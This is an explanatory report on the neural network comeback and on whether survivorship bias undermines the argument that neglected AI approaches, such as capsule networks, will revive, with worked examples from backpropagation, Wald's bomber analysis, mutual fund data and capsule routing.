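# Survivorship bias and the neural network comeback as a model for neglected AI approaches

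## The neural network revival and the argument drawn from it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. They underlie nearly every leading AI system of 2026, but for much of the field's history most AI researchers expected little of them. Interest faded in the second half of the 1960s, recovered in the 1980s and declined again some time after 1990. It came back for good after an image recognition contest in 2012, the year to which the revival is usually dated.

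Some people argue that because the field was wrong about neural networks, it may also be wrong about other ideas it ignores now, and one of those could be the next to make a comeback. This argument relies on a single approach that people remember because it succeeded, so it may well suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes without seeing the failures.

In this report, a paradigm is a broad approach to building AI, with its own basic mechanism, methods and research community. A neglected approach is one that gets a small share of research effort at a given time, whatever its merits.

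### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with one or more hidden layers between the input and output layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences another, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a network shallow if it has up to about three hidden layers and deep if it has more.

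The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, so it has two weights. In this example, the hidden unit leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With an input of 2, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 3, the hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4.

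Training means changing the weights so that this error shrinks. Gradient descent does it by finding, for each weight, the slope of the error (how fast the error rises as the weight goes up) and then moving the weight a small step the other way. Backpropagation is the method for finding the slopes, starting at the output and working backwards:

- At the output, the slope is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
- The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its slope is −4 × 1 = −4.
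- Passing back through the second weight gives the hidden unit a slope of −4 × 3 = −12.
- The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its slope is −12 × 2 = −24.

With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises to 0.74 and the second to 3.04. The output becomes about 4.5 and the squared error drops from 4 to 0.25. Large networks repeat the same procedure for billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples. The backward pass only works if every unit it passes through has a usable slope, which most units in the 1960s lacked.

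### Two declines and two returns

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the most famous early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US military. Its 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what a machine with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot do.

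The standard illustration is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A one-layer perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where b is an adjustable offset, and 0 otherwise. For the output to be 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be zero or less. For the output to be 1 when only one input is 1, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is above zero too. Since b is not positive, subtracting it from that sum leaves w₁ + w₂ + b above zero. The perceptron therefore wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights and offset lets it compute exclusive or.

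In the popular account, which MIT Technology Review follows, the 1969 book made nearly everyone give up, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train deeper networks, and 26 years later computers were powerful enough to take advantage of the discovery. The outline is fair, but the part about the book is doubtful. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, calls the "exclusive or" story a myth, with good reason. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that networks of such units can compute any true-or-false function, and electrical engineers were studying multilayer versions well before the book.

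Researchers lacked a way to train networks with several layers. Bernard Widrow at Stanford trained his one-layer ADALINE machine by gradient descent and tried hard to extend the method to two layers. He later said his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. His units had sharp thresholds, so their output jumped from one value to another. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, which leaves no gradient to pass backwards.

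The timing also fits the popular version poorly. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, dates the first decline from about 1965, four years before the book. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. Widrow's group found a use for single units as adaptive filters. Rosenblatt's group ran out of money, and he died in 1971. Minsky believed that his book had stopped the flow of perceptron papers, but Michael Arbib, another veteran of the period, thought funding and fashion had shifted before it came out.

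Backpropagation was developed more than once. *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (2025) traces the algorithm to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Paul Werbos worked it out for neural networks at Harvard soon afterwards, but his thesis committee told him it was too simple for a doctorate. He sought Minsky's support, and Minsky turned him down because biologists modelled neurons as firing all or nothing. According to Liu, Werbos did not manage to publish the algorithm until 1982. In 1986, *Nature* published the version that caught on, by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams.

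Neural network research revived in the 1980s, but computing power was still limited. Researchers could by then train networks with around 10,000 weights in four layers. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, remembered hearing Hinton talk at Berkeley in about 1981 and going back to the lab with fellow students to build a network. It learned the "exclusive or" function, but on its first real problem it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and the students went back to rule-based systems. Norvig guessed that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds.

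Accounts differ on when the second decline began. Liu dates it from 1990 to 2010 and finds no quarrel or book to explain it. Haigh, who was a student at Manchester at the time, recalls neural networks as new and exciting in the mid-1990s, though he too describes them as marginal until the 2010s. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), places the loss of popularity in the early 2000s. These accounts are compatible if interest faded gradually, with no single event causing the decline.

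In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to label photographs. AlexNet was a deep convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. It ran on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once at low cost. AlexNet beat every rival by a wide margin, including programs that specialists had refined for years, and investment followed almost immediately.

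### How complete the neglect was

The phrase "abandoned for decades" is most accurate for mainstream AI in the 1970s and early 1980s, but it overstates how neglected neural networks were overall. Haigh found that they had vanished from AI textbooks by the time AI became a regular part of computer science teaching. But many of the people who worked on neural networks had never thought of themselves as AI researchers. They called their subject pattern recognition and worked in engineering schools, where the opinion of AI professors counted for less.

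The second decline was milder still. In 1994 two of the seven members of Manchester's AI group worked on neural networks. A new textbook by Stuart Russell and Norvig, which soon became the standard one, covered them in one of its 27 chapters. In 1996 NCR put digit-reading networks from Bell Labs into its commercial check-reading machines. Groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano kept inventing new kinds of network. Even the surprise of 2012 was partly confined to outsiders. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students, on a summer project at Microsoft, had matched in a few months a speech transcription system that the company had spent more than a decade on.

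Liu's scrapbook includes a recollection from an interviewer, who told Norvig that in about 2003 the machine learning researcher Daphne Koller had described neural networks as the state of the art in handwriting recognition but too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. This suggests that researchers who neglected neural networks in those years knew that they worked for handwriting recognition but doubted that they would be useful elsewhere.

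Much of the evidence for this history calls for caution because it consists of participants' memories. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, warn that histories by practitioners carry their authors' biases. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the perceptron dispute, argues that the official story, in which critics had shown neural networks to be a dead end, was itself a result of symbolic AI's rise and its establishment as the legitimate approach. He also argues that the field rewrote this story once neural networks came back. The newer story of unjust dismissal favors neural network researchers, as the older one favored symbolic AI researchers.

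### The revival argument

Set out in steps, the inference from the comeback of neural networks to the likely comeback of some other approach, X, runs as follows:

1. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks.
2. They were wrong to do so.
3. Most AI researchers dismiss approach X today.
4. So approach X has a good chance of success.
5. Because computing power and data have grown in the meantime, the success may come suddenly.

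People who make this argument in print rarely state all five steps. They tend to state two or three and leave the reader to supply the rest.

Marcus comes closest to stating steps 1 to 3 outright. For three decades he has advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of the older tradition. In his Nautilus essay he grants that AI researchers once tried to bury deep learning too soon, and says that Hinton is "just as wrong" to do the same to symbols now. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) quotes a 2018 passage that makes a mild form of step 5: symbolic systems were brittle, but their builders had vastly less data and computing power than researchers have now. Besides drawing the parallel, he points to tasks on which symbolic or mixed systems did better, such as a 2021 competition at the computer game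 NetHack. He expects symbols to join neural networks rather than replace them.

The dismissal Marcus complains of is real but not universal. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding hand-crafted symbolic elements is "probably a mistake", while IBM backs the approach as a path to human-level AI. When Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that betting against deep learning had never worked, Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that inductive arguments from past history are "notoriously weak". His objection also applies to step 4 of the revival argument, which is an inductive argument of the same kind.

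Neuromorphic computing, which models chips and algorithms on the brain, has its own version of the argument. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) write that their field and deep learning "both endured long periods of limited success", and that neuromorphic systems are close to an "AlexNet moment". They add that the breakthrough might need only modest hardware, since AlexNet used two graphics processors. Their claim is more conditional than the slogan, because they say the breakthrough depends on solving a list of open problems. It also omits step 3, because limited success is not the same as dismissal, and they report that research and start-up investment are growing at unprecedented levels.

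Advocates of evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by keeping and varying the best, emphasize step 5. Miikkulainen, Hodjat and colleagues (2018) launched a set of papers under the title *Evolution is the New Deep Learning* and announced that their field was "on the verge of a similar breakthrough". They reasoned that the basic ideas of both fields had existed for decades, that more data and computing power had transformed neural networks, and that evolution stood to gain in a similar way. On this view, the delay is an advantage because data and computing power have grown in the meantime.

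François Chollet and Mike Knoop make a more modest use of the neural network comeback. In 2025 they founded Ndea, a laboratory that works on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that solve a given problem. They say the state of their subject "looks a lot like deep learning circa 2012". They also say that every frontier laboratory has begun to explore it, which makes it a poor example of a dismissed approach. Chollet put the chance of a breakthrough at "small but real", a much weaker claim than step 4.

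Steps 1 and 2, the claims about the past, hold only with qualifications. The neglect was partial, and it may not have been a mistake. Researchers of the 1970s could have been wrong about the idea and still right not to work on it. Liu doubts that anyone could have built much with backpropagation on the computers of the time.

Step 3 needs checking separately for each approach, as does the unstated assumption that the dismissal of X is the same sort of mistake. Capsule networks, spiking networks and evolutionary computation all have defenders who blame the approach's poor results on something other than the idea, such as unsuitable hardware or a rival's head start. Step 4 depends on how much one selected success can show, how often neglected approaches come back, and whether anything visible beforehand, such as the stubbornness of an idea's supporters, predicts which ones will. Step 5 raises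 the separate question of whether the long wait before 2012 made the eventual progress more sudden, and whether that would support forecasts of an abrupt change of paradigm, such as the one made by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

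## Survivorship bias and what a single success can show

The size of survivorship bias is the average of some quantity X among the members of a group that survived a selection process, minus the average among all members, or E[X | survived] − E[X]. This equals the share of members that are missing multiplied by the difference between the survivors' average and the missing members' average. The bias is zero if no members are missing or if the missing members have the same average as the survivors.

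In the revival argument, the group is all the approaches that AI researchers have dismissed, and X is 1 for an approach that came back and 0 for one that did not. Someone who remembers only neural networks sees a comeback rate of 100%. If researchers also dismissed 19 approaches that never returned, the true rate is 5% and the bias is 95 percentage points.

### Missing planes and missing funds

The best-known example comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War. The military could see where enemy fire had hit the bombers that came home, but not where it had hit the ones that crashed. According to Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly over a plane. So if the returning planes had few hits on a part, planes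 hit there had probably crashed.

In the popular version of the story, Wald tells the generals to put armor on the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in Wald's papers, though he accepts Wallis's account of the reasoning.

The papers date from about 1943, and the Center for Naval Analyses published them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). They are more useful than the anecdote because they show how to correct the bias. In one made-up example, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that only enemy fire brings planes down and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. If q is the chance of surviving a hit, the 68 planes with one hit are a fraction q of all those that took one hit, the 29 with two hits are a fraction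 q² of those that took two, and so on. Dividing each count by its fraction gives back the original numbers, which must add up to the 160 planes that did not return unharmed:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a plane survives a hit 85% of the time on average. The engines make up 27% of the plane's area but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. Wald multiplies 0.85 by the ratio of these shares, 0.193/0.269, and gets a 61% chance of surviving a hit to the engines. For the fuselage, with 35% of the area and 39% of the hits, the same calculation gives 95%. A hit to the engines is about eight times as likely to bring the plane down as a hit to the fuselage.

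This only works because Wald knows, or assumes, where bullets land on all planes. He points out that data from the returning planes is not enough, because if none of them has a hole in some area, either bullets never hit that area or every bullet that hits it is fatal. He suggests getting the missing information from the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of dismissed approaches drawn up without regard to what later happened to them.

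Finance has good measurements of the bias because many funds leave records when they close. Lipper, which tracks funds, first reported that 568 American stock funds returned 13.39% on average in 1986. A decade later, when Lipper was counting only the 434 funds still in business, its average for 1986 had risen to 14.65% (Damato, 1997, *Dead-and-Buried Funds Would Alter 'Averages' -- If Included*).

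*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared. Those 725 trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. A list of survivors omits 35% of the funds, so it overstated the average fund's return by roughly 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points a year. The paper's main estimate, which averages returns year by year instead of fund by fund, rises from 0.07 points for one-year periods to 0.37 for five-year periods and about 1 for periods longer than 15 years. The bias grows because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one, and a longer record contains more years of returns that have been filtered by several rounds of closures.

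The bias can be small. Damato also cites estimates of between zero and 0.3 points a year for the decade to 1997. Even in the 1962–1995 sample, two-thirds of the funds survived, which limited how much an investor could be misled by looking only at survivors. A list of famous AI comebacks probably leaves out a much larger share of the approaches that were once neglected.

### Hindsight and choosing cases by their outcome

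Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. It can occur even when no cases are missing. Someone with a complete record of every AI approach since the 1950s could still look back at 1995 and feel that the signs pointed clearly to neural networks. *A normative theory of luck* describes a related error, outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result rather than by how the decision-maker reached it.

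Choosing cases by their outcome, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, is closer to survivorship bias. Farrell (2003), in *Selection bias*, uses the example of someone who wants to show that taking risks leads to business success. That person needs to look at both bold and cautious firms, including successes and failures of each kind. Studying only successful risk-takers would not show how many risk-takers went bankrupt. This differs from survivorship bias because the researcher leaves out failures that were available to study. A management writer who studies 18 great companies could have looked up some bad ones, whereas Wald could not inspect the missing planes, which were at the bottom of the sea or in enemy territory.

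One reader of Farrell's post objected that medical researchers had studied smoking and lung cancer without dwelling on the many smokers who never fell ill. The objection is partly right. Researchers can choose cases by outcome, but they must include both outcomes and compare them, for example by asking whether smoking is more common among lung cancer patients than among other people.

Management writers may not even pick successful firms well. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) compared firms' return on assets with that of their peers and found that only 9 of the 209 firms in nine popular books about corporate success had done significantly better. The books were an informal sample, and some of them measured success differently.

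The revival argument involves both problems. Abandoned AI approaches leave papers behind, so anyone willing to search can find many of the failures, and citing only neural networks is a choice to leave them out. But a failed approach also loses its research groups, its place in textbooks and its advocates, so most people who hear the argument have never come across the failures.

### How a useless risk can look like a good strategy

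In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organizational researcher Jerker Denrell argues that managers who learn by watching other firms see a distorted sample. The firms they can observe are those that have survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. In such a sample, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it has no effect across all firms.

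Suppose 100 firms play safe and each makes a profit of 5. Another 100 firms gamble. Half of them make 15 and half lose 5, so their average profit is also 5. The firms that lose money go out of business. Someone who surveys the market later finds 100 cautious firms making 5 and 50 gamblers making 15, and wrongly concludes that gambling triples profits. Someone who reads only about the 50 most profitable firms finds that all of them gambled. Gambling made profits vary more without raising the average, and the survey missed the losses because the firms that made them had closed.

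The same thing can happen with investments. Carhart and colleagues describe earlier work on funds that all have the same true average return but differ in how much their returns swing. Among the funds that survive, those with bigger swings have higher average returns.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, as Krakovsky (2004) recounts. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought a person would also need these qualities "to fail spectacularly", since losing a great deal on a bad idea takes persistence and other people's money.

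Spending a career on an approach that most colleagues reject looks like a practice of this kind, since it probably makes both fame and obscurity more likely. Denrell also finds that concentrating resources on one thing looks better than spreading them when only survivors are studied, which fits a researcher who works on a single idea for decades. Histories of AI are mostly about people who became famous, so they would make defying the consensus look wise whether or not it is. Still, Denrell's model only shows that this impression could arise without any real benefit. Working on dismissed ideas may still be a good bet, but the biographies of a few winners are poor evidence for it.

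Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed people successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new firm. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still swayed their bets.

### One comeback among 20 approaches

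How much should one comeback change a forecaster's mind? Suppose researchers have neglected 20 approaches, each with the same independent chance p of a great comeback. One forecaster thinks p is 2% and another thinks it is 10%. The chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰, so the chance of at least one comeback is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 33% if p is 2% and 88% if p is 10%.

The news that at least one approach came back is therefore about 2.6 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the news supports one rate over the other. If a forecaster had picked one approach at random in advance and that one had come back, the ratio would have been 5 to 1 (10% to 2%).

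The last row of the table adds a forecaster who checked all 20 approaches and found that exactly one came back. The last column gives the resulting probability that the higher rate is right, for someone who first thought the two rates equally likely.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if p = 2% | Probability if p = 10% | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the 10% rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
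| One approach, picked at random in advance, came back | 2% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| At least one of the 20 came back | 33% | 88% | 2.6 | 73% |
| Exactly one of the 20 came back | 27% | 27% | 1 | 50% |

Someone who first hears about the comeback and then looks up the other 19 approaches ends up back at 50%, because one success in 20 (5%) lies between the two guesses and happens to fit them equally well. Treating the other 19 as final failures is a little harsh, because in 2005 a forecaster might have counted neural networks as a failure too.

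Neural networks don't belong in the first row, even though Hinton and others bet on them long before 2012. Supporters of other approaches bet on theirs too, and people cite Hinton's bet today because it succeeded, so they have picked it after seeing the result.

The ratio of 2.6 also depends on the number of approaches. It would be 4.3 with 5 approaches but only about 1.2 with 100, because among so many approaches at least one comeback is likely at either rate. A forecaster who has no idea how many approaches the field has neglected cannot tell how much evidence a single comeback provides.

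### Possible, common and likely

One comeback proves that p is above zero, and it is strong evidence against rates close to zero. With 20 approaches and a p of 0.1%, the chance of at least one comeback is only 2%, so a comeback favors a rate of 10% over a rate of 0.1% by about 44 to 1. It is much weaker evidence that comebacks are common, because one would be unsurprising even at a rate of 2%.

Even the higher rate would not be enough to support step 4 of the revival argument, that approach X has a good chance of success. If p is 10%, at least one of the 20 approaches will very likely come back, but each one still has a 90% chance of failing. Someone who predicts that some unfashionable approach will return may well be right, but it does not follow that capsule networks or spiking networks will.

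The best reply is that the neural network case can be used more modestly, to refute the claim that dismissed approaches never return. Some people use that claim to reject approaches the field has already tried. One counterexample disproves it, even if the forecaster went looking for one, just as one counterexample disproves a general claim in mathematics.

This reply is correct, but it supports only a weak version of the revival argument. It is enough for Marcus if his comparison between neural networks and symbols means only that dismissal is not proof of failure. For any stronger claim, he needs his other evidence, such as the NetHack competition. Miikkulainen, Hodjat and colleagues need more than this reply because their forecast of a breakthrough for evolutionary computation is a claim about what is likely. Careful skeptics also rarely say "never". They say that comebacks are rare or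 that the approach in question has a specific flaw, and one comeback by a different approach answers neither objection.

Steps 1 and 3 are only the claims that researchers dismissed neural networks and now dismiss X, so survivorship bias does not affect them. Step 2 is vulnerable to hindsight and outcome bias instead, because the success of neural networks in 2012 can make the earlier neglect look like a mistake even if it was reasonable at the time.

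A simulation offers some separate support for the idea that fields drop good ideas by mistake. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists could abandon their own theories for ones that appeared more successful. The more strongly they did this, the better their theories appeared on average, but the real performance of the best theories fell (a correlation of −0.57) while that of the worst improved (0.36). This makes mistaken neglect plausible, but it does not show how often it happens in real fields.

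Step 4 is also weak because neural networks had many features besides being unpopular. For instance, they suited graphics processors, and banks were already using them to read checks in the 1990s. One case cannot show which feature mattered. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Do Success Stories Cause False Beliefs About Success?* quotes the betting experiment's researchers as warning that "almost any feature of interest can appear to be associated with success" if some examples exist.

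To judge whether a trait predicts success, we need to know how common it is among failures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for survivorship bias by giving them the share of good options that have some trait and, in one version, leaving out the share of bad options that have it. The argument from the neural network comeback likewise leaves out what share of failed approaches had been dismissed. Suppose researchers had at some point dismissed 30% of the approaches that eventually succeeded and 90% of those that failed. Learning that an approach had been dismissed would then cut its odds of success to a third of what they were, even though some successful approaches had been dismissed too.

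Step 5, that the comeback may be sudden, relies on the same single case. It may also involve a second round of selection. Sudden comebacks make better stories than gradual ones, so even a list of successful comebacks could make them look more abrupt than they usually are. Evidence about X itself avoids most of these problems. If X has performed badly, researchers can investigate whether the cause was unsuitable hardware or the idea itself, and the answer does not depend on what happened to neural networks.

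## Whether capsule networks failed because of hardware or because of the idea

Supporters of a disappointing approach often argue that it never had suitable tools. This defense is plausible because the computers of the 1980s were too slow for neural networks. Capsule networks, an image recognition design that Hinton and two colleagues at Google Brain introduced in 2017, are a test case. They run badly on standard AI chips, so the defense has some basis. Researchers have also examined trained capsule networks to see whether they work as intended, which gives evidence about the idea itself.

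### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the long wait for deep neural networks to succeed. Backpropagation and deep convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers had to run them on general-purpose processors. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and these processors move all those numbers to and from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, suited this work much better. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that recognized cats. A year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

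Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker's other early example of an idea without the right tools is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer of 1837 that he never managed to build. Programmable computers and neural networks both eventually succeeded, so her examples have the same survivorship problem as the revival argument. Hooker says it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

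Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses capsule networks as its modern example. Hooker argues that AI chips have become so specialized that unusual designs run much more slowly on them. She takes no position on whether capsules are the future of computer vision.

### How a capsule network works

Many convolutional networks use max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small region of an image and discards its exact position. This helps a network recognize an object that has moved a little, but it loses information about how the parts fit together. Such a network may classify a picture as a face even if the mouth is above the eyes.

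*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a network meant to break each image down into a parse tree, a tree of parts and wholes. The network is built from capsules, which are groups of units whose outputs form a vector, where an ordinary unit outputs a single number. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain thing is in the image, and its direction represents that thing's properties, such as position, size and tilt.

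For every image, the network decides afresh which lower capsules (the parts) should feed which higher capsules (the wholes). It does this as follows:

1. Each lower capsule i predicts the vector of each higher capsule j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a table of learned weights: pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. A capsule for a nose, for example, could predict the position and tilt of the face.
2. Each lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones. The share that goes to capsule j is cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), so the shares add up to 1. Every score bᵢⱼ starts at zero, which makes the shares equal.
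3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.
4. A squashing function keeps the direction of this total but brings its length below 1, so that it can serve as a probability: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).
5. The score bᵢⱼ goes up by the dot product of pᵢⱼ and vⱼ, which is large if the prediction points the same way as the result. The network then repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new scores.

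In this procedure, called routing by agreement, a lower capsule sends more of its output to a higher capsule if its prediction matches those of the other lower capsules. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds of routing and trained the weights in Wᵢⱼ by backpropagation.

A network might have lower capsules for a rectangle and a triangle, and higher capsules for a house and a boat. The rectangle and triangle capsules both predict (2, 0) for the house. For the boat they predict (0, 2) and (0, −2), because the two shapes are not arranged as they would be in a boat.

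In the first round, all shares are 0.5. The total for the house is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4, so squashing reduces its length to 4/5 and gives (0.8, 0). The predictions for the boat cancel out, so its total is zero. Each shape's agreement with the house is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and its agreement with the boat is 0. The share that each shape sends to the house therefore rises to exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0)) = 4.95/5.95, or about 0.83. In the second round, the total for the house has a length of 3.33, which squashing reduces to 0.92. Agreement has raised the estimated probability of a house from 80% to 92%, while the boat stays at zero.

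### The results of 2017

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network got 0.25% of the test images wrong, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. The difference was larger for pairs of overlapping digits, with error rates of 5.2% for the capsule network and 8.1% for a convolutional network. Routing seemed to help here, because the capsule network's error rate was 7.5% with one round of routing instead of three.

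Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on upright digits and tested them on AffNIST, a set of rotated, stretched and shifted digits. The capsule network recognized 79% of them and the convolutional network 66%. This was the most important result for judging the idea, because capsules were supposed to cope with new viewpoints.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, was harder. Seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, which the paper describes as roughly what convolutional networks first achieved on it. The paper attributes this result to the photographs' cluttered backgrounds, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in an image.

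Sabour and colleagues ended with a brief revival argument, comparing capsules to the speech recognition neural networks of about 2000. Those networks had good theoretical reasons behind them but needed many small improvements before they could beat a mature technology.

### The case for blaming the tools

Paul Barham and Michael Isard argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that chips and software have become so well adapted to a few popular operations that unusual ones are hard to study. They ran into this problem when they worked on capsules. AI chips get their speed from kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Engineers tune the most common kernels by hand, but nobody had tuned kernels for the operations that capsules need.

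A researcher can use a program to generate a new kernel. Barham and Isard tried this with an ordinary convolution, and after an hour of searching the result was still eight times too slow. In about 17 minutes, one tool did produce a kernel that beat a hand-tuned version, but a whole network needs many kernels. The fastest practical way to run convolutional capsules was to build them from operations the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

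*Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, reports that Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic operations and a sixteenth of the weights of their convolutional network. It still ran much more slowly, and it ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. The tools must therefore have caused the slowdown and the extra memory use.

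This is good evidence that the hardware lottery is real and that it put capsule networks at a disadvantage. But the evidence only concerns speed and memory, and capsule networks could be inaccurate as well as slow.

### Telling poor tools from a poor idea

The two explanations lead to different expectations about experiments that someone can actually run:

| Experiment | If the tools are to blame | If the idea is to blame |
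|---|---|---|
| Compare networks with equal numbers of weights or operations, ignoring running time | The approach matches or beats its rivals | It loses |
| Remove the part that makes the approach distinctive | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Make the networks bigger and wait as long as it takes | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stalls or falls |
| Write faster code or build a suitable chip, then use it to train larger networks | The approach catches up | The gap remains |

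Counting operations instead of seconds matters in the first comparison because running times already reflect the advantage of well-tuned kernels. Small tasks are also useful, because when a network is small enough to train easily even with inefficient software, slow chips are a poor explanation for low accuracy.

In 2023 the best capsule network on ImageNet labeled 60% of the photographs correctly, while the best networks of other kinds reached about 90%. This is the comparison people are most likely to quote, but it does not help much in deciding whether the hardware or the idea was at fault. The other networks had far more engineering and computing power behind them, so we would expect a large gap either way.

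### Fairer rivals on small images

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, revisited the digit tasks and found that the original 2017 comparison had used a weak convolutional network. It had smaller filters than the capsule network and lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each feature over the whole image.

One study compared the capsule network with a plain network that had the same two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling and an output layer. To make the test fair, the researchers stopped training each network once it classified about 99.2% of ordinary digits correctly. On distorted digits, the plain network then scored 94% and the capsule network 79%, although the plain network had only 5.3 million weights to the capsule network's 13.5 million. The plain network also scored higher at all five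 filter sizes tested. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory behind capsules, because global average pooling discards the positions that capsules were meant to preserve.

Pooling does hurt performance on overlapping digits, where the network has to keep two objects apart. For that task, Gu and colleagues used a different convolutional network, with large filters and no pooling, which scored 97.1% against the capsule network's 95.2%. They point out that no single convolutional network did best on every task. A defender of capsules could fairly argue that one design that does reasonably well on both tasks has some value.

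Gu and colleagues also tested a simplified capsule network with and without routing. Routing lowered accuracy on distorted digits from 93.6% to 90.1% but raised it on overlapping digits from 90.1% to 93.3%. They attributed the gain to the extra flexibility that routing gives the network, which a convolutional network can get in other ways.

The images were tiny and the networks had only a few million weights, so the chips available in 2021 can hardly explain the results. The comparison matched the networks roughly by size and did not count operations, but the simpler network did better on distorted digits.

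### Inside trained capsule networks

In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues asked whether the parse tree ever forms. They trained 121 versions of the capsule network with one to eight routing layers, 81 for the digit tests and 40 for CIFAR-10. The largest used all 48 gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory.

If a network builds a parse tree, a part should belong to different wholes in different images. Mitterreiter and colleagues therefore measured how much each capsule's routing changed from one image to the next, and converted this into an effective number of targets. A capsule that sent its whole output to one target for each image, and used all 16 possible targets equally often across images, would score 16. In ten training runs of a network with five layers of capsules, the average scores in the second and third layers were only 1.7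 and 1.8, which means the routes were almost fixed whatever the image showed.

Other signs of a parse tree were missing. All the capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so they could not have represented parts that only some images contain. When the researchers rotated or stretched an image, the lengths of the capsules' vectors changed, although only their directions should have.

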